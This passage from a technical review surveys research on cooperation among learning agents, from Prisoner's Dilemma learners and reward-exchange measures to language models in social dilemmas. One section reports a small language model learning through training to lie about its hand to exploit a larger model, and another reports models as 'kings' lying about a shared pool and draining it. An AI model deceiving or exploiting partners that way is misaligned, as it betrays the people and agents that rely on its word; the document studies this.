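LOLA and Advantage Alignment build assumptions about the partner into the learning rule. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got ordinary self-interested learners to cooperate by changing only the population the learners trained with.

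The game was a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds. Mutual cooperation gave each player a reward of 1, and mutual defection gave each 0. If only one player defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator got −1. Each learning agent had a small recurrent network that took in the whole history of the current game. It played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed agent drawn at random. Each fixed agent had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learner had to work out which kind of partner it had from the partner's moves alone.

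The team used two learning algorithms, A2C and Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). A2C is a standard actor-critic method. PPI trains a network to predict the next moves and rewards, uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and makes the agent more likely to choose actions that did better in simulation. Learners cooperated with each other under both algorithms, across ten random seeds.

Two changes each brought back mutual defection:

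- **No fixed agents.** The learners trained only with one another.
- **Known identities.** The learners still met the mixed population, but at the start of each game they received the fixed agent's five probabilities or a signal that the partner was a learner.

The second change is more informative because it kept the same partners and removed only the need to identify them. The first is a little harder to interpret for PPI, because the team changed the pretraining data as well as the partners. They had pretrained PPI's network on 200,000 games between fixed agents, but for this test they used random moves instead. For A2C, they changed only the partners.

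### From exploitation to cooperation

To explain the result, Weis and colleagues trained agents in stages. They first trained an agent only against random fixed partners. It learned to identify a partner within a game and switch to the best reply, without any change to its network's weights. This is called in-context learning.

They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion: it took more than its share while making cooperation the frozen agent's best reply. For example, suppose an agent cooperates 80% of the time after its partner has cooperated, and never after its partner has defected. In the long run, a partner that always cooperates averages $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.6$ per round, while this agent averages 1.2. A partner that always defects gets 0. An agent that adapts within the game will therefore cooperate, so its ability to adapt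 makes it exploitable. In the experiment, the A2C extortioner earned about 1.25 per round, more than the 1 from mutual cooperation, and the PPI extortioner earned about 0.9.

In the last stage, two extortioners trained against each other. If both use the simple strategy above, they eventually defect in the same round and never cooperate again, so both average 0 in a long game. Either could earn 0.6 by always cooperating. Each therefore gives the other an incentive to cooperate, and learning pushes both towards cooperation. The PPI agents became more cooperative, both within each game and over training. The A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later fell back into defection.

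In the mixed population, all of these stages happen at once. The fixed agents keep the learners adaptable, adaptability makes them open to extortion, and mutual extortion turns into cooperation. The stages are good evidence that cooperation can arise this way. The A2C collapses suggest that the process isn't always stable, and the mixed population may help by giving agents a constant reason to adapt.

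The trained agents are hard to label as cooperators or defectors. Partway through training, they already defected heavily against fixed agents that didn't reciprocate, but were moving towards cooperation with other learners. A researcher who tested one of them only against random strategies might classify it as selfish.

Equilibrium analysis would not have predicted this outcome. If both players know which round is last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for small networks to behave as if the game had no end, though a larger network that learned to count the rounds might behave differently.

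### A partner that reciprocates

The clearest test pairs the same standard selfish learner with three different partners. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) did this with PPO in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, using a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1.

| Partner of the PPO agent | PPO agent's reward per round | Partner's reward per round |
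|---|---|---|
| Another PPO agent | 1 | 1 |
| An agent that always follows a cooperative policy | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| An agent that reciprocates | About 3 | About 3 |

With the same reward and algorithm, the PPO agent defected against other PPO agents, exploited the unconditional cooperator and cooperated with the reciprocator. Its combined reward with the reciprocator was 5.99 out of a possible 6, whether the reciprocator's policies were frozen or still learning.

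The reciprocator observes only its own rewards. It learns to predict how its partner will respond to each action, and estimates the partner's interests from the return it would expect in the partner's place. Its cooperative policy adds this estimate to its own expected return, and its hostile policy subtracts it. The agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of how much worse off the partner's moves leave it than a cooperator's would. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses the hostile policy for a set number of steps and then returns to cooperating. The method requires both players to have the same actions and the same ranking of outcomes, though not the same payoffs.

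Reciprocity had less effect in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Cleanup on a grid of 20 squares. The PPO agent removed 189 ± 22 units of dirt with a reciprocating partner and 160 ± 40 with another PPO agent. The pair's combined reward was 16 ± 2 with the reciprocator, 18 ± 5 with the unconditional cooperator and 14 ± 5 for two PPO agents. With only five runs and so much overlap, these differences could be due to chance.

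A weaker effect makes sense, because retaliation here mostly meant stunning the partner, and a stunned agent can't clean. The partner also still has to discover cleaning for itself, as with the fines in Cleanup, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperating is one of only two actions.

### Who meets whom

In larger populations, the outcome can depend on which agents meet. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) placed 32 deep Q-network agents on networks and had them play the Prisoner's Dilemma with randomly chosen neighbours. Each agent saw only its current partner's last action. The reward and the learner were the same on all 300 networks.

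Denser networks led to more defection. In networks where each possible link existed with a fixed probability, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once that probability exceeded 0.2, or about six neighbours per agent. In another set of networks, every agent started with four links and the researchers rewired some of them at random, which shortened the average path between agents without changing the number of links. Mutual defection occurred in less than 60% of games when the average path was longer than 3.5 steps, and could exceed 90% when it was shorter than 3.

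Son and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that an agent with many neighbours rarely meets the same kind of partner several times in a row, which they compare to having a lower discount factor. With their payoffs and a partner that copies the agent's previous action, the agent's return at a discount factor of 0.99 is 20 if it always cooperates and −19.5 if it always defects. At a discount factor of 0.2, both strategies return 0.25. The comparison is loose because the next partner can also see the agent's last action and punish it for what it did to somebody else.

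Their other explanation is that defection spreads faster when paths are short. The rewired networks are the best evidence for this, because rewiring keeps the number of links the same. But it also breaks up clusters, in which an agent's neighbours are neighbours of each other, so the loss of clustering could be responsible instead.

Letting agents choose their partners helped cooperation spread, except when they saw a partner's identity and only one past action. In that case, fewer than 30% of games ended in mutual cooperation. With five or ten past actions, the share rose above 50%, and the effect of identity was no longer clear. The researchers argue that identity hindered cooperation because a defector only has to learn to exploit the one agent it selects, while a popular cooperator has to learn separately to retaliate against each agent that exploits it.

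Agents in Weis and colleagues' experiment also cooperated less when they could identify their partners, though for a different reason. In both cases, agents that had to judge a partner by its behaviour cooperated more than agents that could look up its identity. An experimenter should therefore check whether agents can tell one another apart, for example by colour, before comparing two results.

### Does cooperation carry over to strangers?

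Melting Pot tests trained agents in a familiar environment with unfamiliar co-players. In the procedure *Melting Pot 2.0* describes, the agents cannot train with these co-players beforehand, and they usually play alongside some familiar agents too. The score is the average return of the agents being tested.

*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 contest that used this procedure to test how well cooperative skills transfer to new partners. 23 teams took part, and the organisers tested the final entries in 51 scenarios the teams had not seen. The winning entry used a hard-coded policy tailored to particular environments. Tešić and colleagues estimated each entry's cooperative abilities from its pattern of scores. The top entries tended to do well where a scenario required no cooperation, and some lower-scoring entries had stronger cooperative abilities.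 The ranking is therefore poor evidence that learned cooperation transfers.

Advantage Alignment has a better result in one of these environments, Commons Harvest. Five copies of the trained agent shared the orchard with two unfamiliar agents that over-harvested. On a scale where 0 is a random agent and 1 a strong exploiter, the copies scored 1.63 on average, while none of the other methods scored above 0.94. The copies also kept more apple patches alive for longer than PPO agents did. That score comes from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

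### Adding the partners to the forecast

Knowing that an agent maximizes only its own points in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma isn't enough to predict whether it will cooperate. If its partners' strategies are fixed, a forecaster can calculate that the agent does best by defecting against a partner that always defects, and by cooperating with one that copies the agent's previous move if later rewards count for enough.

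Behavior is harder to predict when the partners are also learning. Weis and colleagues did predict cooperation before their experiment, but they needed a theory of how the whole population learns, in addition to the payoffs. They used a theory of extortion that Meulemans and colleagues had developed for agents with built-in knowledge of one another's learning.

To make experiments comparable, researchers should report which agents trained together, in what proportions, how often the same pair met and what each agent could see about the other. They could also learn a lot, without further training, by testing each trained agent against a partner that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that copies the agent's behavior, and one trained from a different random seed.

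Most of this evidence comes from two players with two actions each, where an agent always knows who harmed it. Morri and colleagues restricted their method to two players for this reason. The many-player form of Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues also give in their 2026 work on the climate simulation, adds up the advantages of all co-players:

$$A^{*,i}_t = A^i_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^i_k\right)\sum_{j\neq i}A^j_t$$

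The record in brackets doesn't show who caused a bad result, and the last sum weights every co-player equally. An agent that has suffered from one over-harvester therefore becomes less inclined to help any of the others.

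## Measuring how much an agent's reward must change

Most of the tests so far keep each agent's reward fixed and change something else, such as the number of agents, the supply of apples or the partners. The opposite test keeps the game fixed and increases each agent's stake in its co-players' rewards until the group cooperates. The stake at which cooperation begins measures how far the individual's interest diverges from the group's.

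### Reward exchange

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) proposed the measure for matrix games, and in 2025 Willis and colleagues extended it to games that are too complex to solve on paper. Under reward exchange, every agent keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and splits the rest equally among its $n-1$ co-players. Agent $i$ then learns from

$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

The exchange redistributes rewards among the agents without changing the total. Rewards stay the same at $s = 1$, while at $s = 1/n$ every agent receives the group's average, which is the team reward of earlier sections.

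The self-interest level, $s^*$, is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while cooperation remains its best choice whatever the others do. It lies between $1/n$ and 1. The lower bound holds because an agent that keeps $1/n$ gains exactly when the group's total reward rises, and cooperating always raises that total under the stricter definition of a social dilemma that Willis and colleagues use. A level near 1 means that agents need only a small stake in one another's success.

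### The Prisoner's Dilemma

With payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, players who make the same choice exchange equal amounts, so each still gets 3 or 1. If only one defects, the defector keeps $4s$ and the cooperator receives $4(1-s)$.

- Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if $3 > 4s$, that is, $s < 3/4$.
- Against a defector, cooperating is better if $4(1-s) > 1$, which also gives $s < 3/4$.

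So $s^* = 3/4$. (At exactly 3/4 the players are indifferent, so the level is strictly speaking a limit.)

| Share kept | Cooperate against a cooperator | Defect against a cooperator | Cooperate against a defector | Defect against a defector | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Defect |
| 0.8 | 3 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1 | Defect |
| 0.75 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1 | Cooperate |
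| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |

More generally, suppose that defecting earns an agent $g$ more and costs its co-players $h$ in total. Cooperating is better if

$$s\,g < \frac{1-s}{n-1}\,h, \quad \text{that is,} \quad s < \frac{h}{h+(n-1)\,g}$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, $g$ is 1 and $h$ is 3. In the versions of Chicken and the Stag Hunt from the start of this reference, $g$ is 1 and $h$ is 2 wherever defecting is tempting, so both have a level of 2/3. By this measure the Prisoner's Dilemma is the easiest of the three to resolve, even though it is the only one in which defecting is always the better choice, because the level depends on how much harm a selfish gain does and not on how often defecting is tempting.

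### More players

If cooperating still costs an agent 1 and gives its co-players 3 in total, the formula becomes $s^* = 3/(n+2)$.

| Players | Self-interest level | Lowest possible level ($1/n$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 12 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

The level falls, even though the gain from defecting and the harm it does stay the same, because each co-player receives a smaller part of the benefit and so has less to give back. Levels from games with different numbers of players are therefore not directly comparable. It is better to compare the weight of an agent's own reward relative to that of one co-player's, which is $s(n-1)/(1-s)$. At the self-interest level, this ratio is 3 in every row.

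Equal splitting can also make players give away more reward than necessary. Willis and colleagues (2023) describe a three-player game in which each player's cooperation benefits only the next player in a circle. With equal splitting, each player can keep 60% of its reward. If each player instead shares only with the one who helps it, each can keep 75%, however many players are in the circle.

An experimenter with a Schelling diagram can calculate the self-interest level without training agents under the exchange. In the invented five-player example from the section on checking a game, an agent whose four co-players all cooperate gets 15 by defecting and 11 by cooperating, so $g$ is 4. Its defection lowers the others' combined return from 44 to 36, so $h$ is 8, and the formula gives 8/24, or 1/3. With three cooperating co-players it gives 0.43, and with two it gives 0.75. The self-interest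 level is the lowest of these, 1/3. This result holds only for the two policies in the diagram, and a trained agent may find a more tempting policy.

### Estimating the level by training

In 2025, Willis and colleagues let a learning algorithm look for tempting policies. They consider a group fully cooperative if it earns as much in total as groups that share everything equally. Their procedure has five steps:

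1. Train the agents with individual rewards, adding players one at a time up to the full group. In Commons Harvest this ends in the collapse described earlier.
2. Turn on the exchange and lower $s$ in nine steps, training for 9,000 episodes at each. With seven players the shares run from 0.77 down to 0.14.
3. Repeat everything with five random seeds, and average the group's total return at the end of each step.
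4. Take the share with the highest average, and test whether each of the others did significantly worse. The team used a one-sided Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with one control, and accepted a p-value below 0.1.
5. The estimate is the largest share that did not do significantly worse.

Nobody can test every possible starting point, so the team deliberately started with selfish agents, whose behavior should be hard to unlearn. If agents that have learned to strip the orchard still become cooperative, cooperation is probably the only outcome learning can settle on.

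| Game | Players | Estimated self-interest level | Weight of own reward relative to one co-player's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 2.5 to 3 |
| Cleanup | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 2 to 2.5 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | None, because the game is not a dilemma | – |

The estimates are ranges because the team tested no shares in between. In Commons Harvest, groups that ate every apple early had a total return of only about 100. All five runs had recovered to their best performance by the time the share reached 0.29, and every larger share gave significantly worse results. In Externality Mushrooms, more sharing slightly lowered the total return, as one might expect in a game with little conflict of interest. In Cleanup, the decision can be close.

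| Share kept in Cleanup | Average total return | Standard deviation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3,646 | 416 | 0.00 |
| 0.29 | 4,173 | 374 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 4,613 | 439 | Best result |
| 0.22 | 4,289 | 674 | 0.20 |
| 0.18 | 4,313 | 504 | 0.17 |

Sharing also changed how the group divided the work. In a recording from the end of training, when all seven agents shared equally, one agent cleaned full-time and picked no apples. At the estimated level of 0.25, such a cleaner would still do fairly well. If the other six each picked 100 apples, the cleaner would receive 75 and each picker 87.5.

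### What the number offers a forecaster

The level puts very different games on one scale. On that scale, Commons Harvest is about as severe as the seven-player Prisoner's Dilemma in the table above, and Cleanup is slightly more severe. A designer could also estimate the level before and after a change to a game, such as making apples scarcer or adding a way to punish. Willis and colleagues suggest this but have not done it.

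The level is less useful for predicting what agents will do with their original rewards. Agents below it should learn to cooperate from any starting point, but those above it may or may not. When the team started from seven agents that had only played alone, groups that kept slightly more than the estimated range also became cooperative, though more slowly. Similarly, Willis and colleagues (2023) argue that a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds has the same level as a single round, yet the learners that Weis and colleagues trained in a varied population cooperated over 100 rounds without exchanging anything.

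A comparison with the earlier arithmetic of shared cost shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose again that taking an apple costs the group $c$ later apples, spread equally over $n$ agents. Under reward exchange the taker keeps only $s$ of the apple and still bears $c/n$ of the loss, so restraint pays if

$$s < \frac{c}{n}$$

No single value of $c$ fits both experiments. A value of 4.5 fits the collapse at five agents but predicts a level of 0.64 for seven, about twice the measured level. The measured level implies a $c$ between 2.0 and 2.3, but with $c$ that low, even groups of three should have collapsed.

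This is probably because an apple left on the tree is worth less when others are about to take it. The collapse began in groups that were holding back, while the self-interest level describes how much sharing is needed to stop over-harvesting once everyone is doing it. An estimate of the necessary sharing based on the collapse would have been far too low.

### How firm the estimates are

In Cleanup, the p-value at a share of 0.29 was 0.06, so the more common threshold of 0.05 would have raised the estimate to 0.29, the same as in Commons Harvest. The apparent difference between the two games could therefore result from the choice of threshold.

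Using only five seeds makes this worse and tends to bias the reported level upward. The procedure accepts any share that isn't significantly worse than the best, and when runs are few or noisy, hardly any share is significantly worse. The reported level therefore tends to be high, which makes the dilemma look mild. The choice of control has the opposite effect. Dunnett's test assumes a control chosen in advance, but here the control is whichever share did best, partly by luck, so the others look worse than they are.

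The steps also mix the effects of sharing and training time. By the time agents in Commons Harvest kept 0.29, they had already trained for four stages under the exchange. Some groups might have recovered at 0.33 if they had stayed there as long, so a group held at 0.33 throughout would be a good control. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that longer training or more seeds could change the result slightly.

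Finally, the estimates come from one algorithm, PPO, and earlier sections showed that agents with the same reward can behave differently when trained with another algorithm. Reward exchange also gives a cleaning agent faster feedback, as a team reward does. The measured level therefore reflects both incentives and the difficulty of learning.

SocialJax results give some idea of how much the set-up matters. Guo and colleagues trained PPO agents at five degrees of reward sharing and looked for the smallest that reached 95% of the best return. They don't present these figures as formal estimates of the self-interest level. The last column converts their ratios into the share of reward each agent keeps.

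| Game | Players | Return with individual rewards | Best return | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard, open | 7 | 67 | 420 | 0.14 |
| Orchard, two closed rooms | 7 | 71 | 338 | 0.18 |
| Cleanup | 7 | 0 | 1,780 | 0.25 |
| Mushrooms | 5 | 232 | 415 | 0.33 |
| Gift Refinement | 5 | 105 | 505 | 0.20 |
| Coop Mining | 6 | 446 | 741 | 0.44 |

The share for Cleanup is again 0.25, but the next larger share tested was 0.4, so the agreement is loose. The open orchard needed full sharing, unlike Commons Harvest in the other experiment, though a share of 0.18 came close, reaching 94% of the best return.

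The results differ most for Mushrooms, where sharing nearly doubled the return even though Willis and colleagues found that the game was not a dilemma. Their agents discovered the benefit of green mushrooms only when players joined one at a time. Without such a curriculum, sharing may help agents find a strategy that was already in their interest, in which case the gain would measure a failure to learn. The two versions of the game also have different regrowth rules, which could explain some of the difference.

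In Cleanup, agents earned 970 when they shared rewards equally and 1,780 when they kept a quarter of their own. Willis and colleagues also got their best results in both Cleanup and Commons Harvest at the estimated level rather than with a team reward. Performance under a team reward is therefore a poor estimate of the best a group can do. Keeping some individual reward probably helps by reducing the lazy agent problem.

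### Would agents agree to it?

The level works as a measurement whether or not agents would accept the exchange, because an experimenter can impose it. Using the exchange as a remedy requires rewards that all agents value equally and an agreement that nobody can break. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players should agree to the exchange, since each gets 3 instead of 1. In Chicken, as Willis and colleagues point out, a player who thinks the other will swerve anyway expects 4 and has no reason to agree to an exchange that gives them 3.

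Contracts can ask for less. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let one agent propose payments that depend on what happens in the game, and any other agent can veto the proposal. Once everyone has accepted, agents remain free to act as they like, but the payments are automatic. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a fine of 1.5 from a defector to the other player is enough:

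| Row player's payoff | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3 | 1.5 |
| Row defects | 2.5 | 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, and no money changes hands if both cooperate. Reward exchange, by contrast, would redistribute at least a quarter of everything the players earn.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can observe the whole game and write sufficiently detailed contracts, self-interested play leads to the highest possible total reward. The proof covers equilibria in which no agent relies on a threat it wouldn't carry out. The proposer takes the entire gain from the contract, so the other agents are no better off than without one. If several agents can make proposals, the guarantee may fail.

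In their experiments with two, four and eight agents, the contracts were much simpler. In Cleanup, the other agents transferred up to 0.2 reward to an agent for each piece of waste it removed. In Harvest, an agent transferred up to 10 reward to the others when it took an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby. Agents first trained under random contracts, then learned which to propose and accept. They earned more in total than agents without contracts, except in two-agent Harvest, where the agents had enough room to avoid each other. However, the researchers had to decide in advance which behaviour to reward or penalise. Reward exchange doesn't require this, so it is the better measuring tool when nobody has yet identified the harmful behaviour in a game.

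A fixed fine also stops working if the rewards change. If every payoff in the table were ten times as large, defecting would gain a player 10, and a fine of 1.5 would no longer deter defection. The self-interest level would still be 3/4, because it depends only on the ratio of gain to harm.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* describes DRIVE, a system of incentives that adjust automatically. An agent that does at least as well as expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average reward minus the reward it received from the sender. The sender adds the lowest reply to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the reply it sent from its own reward. When only one agent defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, this exchange can in effect swap the two payoffs, so the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets 4.

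The researchers ran each method 20 times in several games, including a twelve-agent Harvest, while rewards grew, shrank or fluctuated. DRIVE agents kept cooperating except for brief dips when rewards came close to zero. Agents that exchanged fixed tokens worth 1 cooperated less in almost every case. DRIVE relies on honest reports, because an agent that sends a false reply can penalise a neighbour that did nothing wrong. If no agents take part, the original dilemma returns.

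## Repeating the tests with language models

Most of the agents so far started with random network weights, so they learned all their behaviour in the game itself. Before the game starts, a language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, in which people share, bargain, cheat and analyse the Prisoner's Dilemma, and its developer has trained it further to follow instructions and avoid harm. If it limits its catch in a simulated fishery, the reason may be the game's incentives, a habit from its earlier training or the wording of its instructions.

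Researchers have run two kinds of study with language models. In one, they continue to train the model on rewards from the game, which can show whether the reward changes its behaviour. In the other, they only describe the game in a prompt and record what the model does. Prompting states an objective but doesn't change the model's weights or train it to maximise a reward. A prompted group ruining a fishery is therefore no evidence of what reward training would teach.

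### Three games for two players

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) reports the most complete experiment with reward training, which used three games of ten rounds each.

One test is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. This game almost certainly appears in the models' training data, so the prompt omits its name and refers to the two actions as A and B.

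In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players can see all the values. Each player claims a quantity of every item, and if the claims exceed the supply, the players split it in proportion to their claims. The pair earns most when each item goes to whoever values it more, but a player earns more individually by claiming everything.

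Trust-and-Split, which the team designed for this study, adds conversation. Two players each get a private hand of rock, paper or scissors and divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both claim coins. The game reveals the hands and claims before the next round, so a player can find out that its partner lied.

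The payoffs follow from these rules. Suppose a cooperator claims all ten coins with a winning hand and none with a losing one, while a greedy player always claims ten. If both players know whose hand wins, the row player's average per round is:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 50 | 25 |
| Is greedy | 52.5 | 27.5 |

This is a mild Prisoner's Dilemma. A greedy player gains 2.5 and its partner loses 25, so by the formula in the previous section the self-interest level is 25/27.5, or 0.91. Each player would need to give away only about a tenth of its reward to make cooperation the better choice.

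### From cooperation to greed

Piche and colleagues trained small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Their algorithm, multi-agent GRPO, runs a group of games from the same random seed and makes a model's replies more likely if they led to a higher return than the replies in the other games. Each model played against itself, and each side learned only from its own reward.

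In the disguised Prisoner's Dilemma, every model's payoff started above the level for mutual defection and drifted down towards it. The models therefore began with a habit of cooperating, which training on individual reward removed.

The other two games are weaker evidence for this. Only the Qwen models rose above the greedy payoff for a while before falling back. The Llama and Gemma models began with low scores and went straight to greedy play, so they may not have been cooperating reliably before training. In Split No-Comm, the trained models claimed as much as they could of every item, even those they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins.

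The individual reward, rather than training itself, damaged the models' cooperation. When the team trained Qwen-2.5-7B with the same algorithm on the sum of both players' rewards, pairs averaged 49.9 out of a possible 50 per round in Trust-and-Split. Pairs in which each model was trained on its own reward averaged 27.5.

A known last round could also encourage defection, as in any game of fixed length, but the team reports no difference when it randomized the length.

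### Exploiting a stronger model

In another experiment, Qwen-2.5-7B learned by playing Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that stayed fixed and used little reasoning. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to take advantage of the large one, sometimes by claiming that scissors beats rock so that its losing hand appeared to win. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this claim. In the paper's example, the larger model reasoned about arithmetic but not about whether its partner might be lying.

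The result held on average over three runs. A single run against GPT-5 nano showed the same pattern after about 150 steps.

The small model lied about its hand here but was honest in self-play, although its reward was the same. Lying was useful against a partner that believed the lie and cooperated, but of little use against one that claimed ten coins anyway. Neither the reward alone nor the model's behavior in self-play was enough to predict the lie.

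The contest was unequal because the small model could practise against the large one for hundreds of steps, while the large one started every game without any record of the earlier ones. The experiment shows that a trained model can easily beat an untrained one, but not that the large model would still lose if it could learn too.

### Advantage Alignment and summed rewards

The team then trained Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment, the update described earlier that makes an agent return both help and harm. The table gives average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split over eight runs.

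| Agent trained with | Partner trained with | Agent | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | Summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on summed rewards do best when paired with each other, but they are also the easiest to exploit. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gain somewhat less from cooperation but are better protected against exploitation, and they take some advantage of partners that never retaliate. A new learner trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, because acting greedily no longer earned it more reward.

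Two of the eight runs behind the 41.6 average ended with the agents playing greedily. If those pairs earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46.

The agents normally played half their games against stored earlier versions of themselves. Without this variety of partners, they fell back to the greedy payoff in Split No-Comm. But playing against stored versions wasn't enough in any of the three games without the Advantage Alignment term. Weis and colleagues, by contrast, got small networks to cooperate with no special update by having them also play against fixed strategies drawn at random. Earlier versions of one model are probably too alike to have the same effect.

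The method may not transfer easily to other models. Three runs with Olmo 3 7B, using the same settings, ended in malformed text. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat takes less compute than training, but it also had limited success. The model followed the instructions in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not cooperate reliably in the other two games.

### Draining a shared energy reserve

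Most experiments with prompted models build on GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In GovSim, groups of language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, reports that only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource, and that most failures came from poor reasoning about long-term consequences.

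GovSim showed that such groups often fail. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested when they begin to fail. Four copies of one model each ran a household with solar-style daytime surplus and night-time demand. Each household needed 2.75 kWh a night beyond what its own battery supplied, or 11 kWh for the group. To cover this shortfall, a household could draw from a shared reserve, cut its demand or buy backup power from the grid. The prompt told each agent to keep its own supply going and warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everyone. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know the run would last 24 rounds.

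The reserve refilled fastest when half full. The four main conditions differed only in the refill rate. The table gives the average shortfall below the half-full level as a share of that level, so 0 means no shortfall and 1 would mean an empty reserve throughout. Each figure is an average of ten runs.

| Fastest refilling per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
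| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 kWh | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 10.00 kWh | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

All three models preserved the reserve until demand exceeded the maximum refill rate, and then overdrew it. This is a cleaner test of scarcity than most tests with trained agents, but it shows overuse rather than aggression, because the households could not attack one another.

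Ignoring wear on the storage, the households needed to save only 1.83 kWh per round between them to preserve the reserve at the lowest rate, or about 0.46 kWh each out of a nightly demand of 10 kWh.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the depletion self-defeating because more than 93% of the backup power use at the lowest rate came in the second half of the run. That is convincing for a long run but less so for one of 24 rounds. Their benchmark counts a kWh of reduced demand as half as bad as a kWh of backup power, so saving 1.83 kWh in each of 24 rounds would count as much as using 22 kWh of backup power. The GPT groups used 16.8 kWh of backup power, so unless they also cut their demand substantially, they lost nothing within the run by draining the reserve. The Gemini and Grok groups used 39.7 and 28.4 kWh, which is harder to defend.

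The researchers also calculated how selfish households would behave in an approximate equilibrium. With a discount factor of 0.95, the households preserved the reserve, but with 0.90 they drained it about as much as the models did. The equilibrium prediction therefore depends on the discount factor, which the prompt didn't specify. The instruction to keep the supply going "for as long as the run lasts" left open how much the future should count.

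The team compared the models with a calculated planner, but this comparison can't show whether the models drained the reserve because they planned poorly or because control was divided among them. Having one copy of the model run all four households would test this, since a single copy would still drain the reserve if poor planning were the cause.

### Unequal power

Borah adapted a laboratory experiment with people in which one participant has more power than the rest. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds, and each can take up to $30 per round. Whatever remains doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. For every $3 an agent takes, it earns 1 point but loses 0.75 from its share of what is left, and the other three also lose 0.75 each.

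In the "boss" version, one agent moves last, after seeing what the others took, and has the same $30 limit. A "king" also moves last but may take everything left. In another version, the king tells the others how large the pool is and can lie about it. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the pool survived all twelve rounds.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
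| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each figure comes from only five runs, so 40% means two runs. The large differences are still hard to explain by chance. GPT-5 preserved the pool in every run among equals and with a boss, but lost it in every run where one copy became king. In the runs shown for GPT-4o and o3 where the pool survived, the king took little until the last round and then took a large share, which is also what a selfish king who planned ahead would do.

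Borah also tested the models' reasoning outside the game, with 50 questions on each of four skills. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time in these tests, but still ruined the pool within a round or two under a king. The model o4-mini detected every false announcement about the size of the pool, but its groups lasted 1.2 rounds on average when the king could lie. The amount the dominant agent took tracked survival far more closely than the test results did, with a correlation of −0.93 across six models. However, it has limited use as a forecast because measuring it requires running the group.

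Borah's "efficiency" measure can be misleading because it is highest when agents take as much as the pool can sustain, whereas total payoff is highest when they take nothing. Among equals, GPT-4o earned more in total than GPT-5 (1,052 against 925) but scored lower on efficiency (0.81 against 1).

### Laws that agents write themselves

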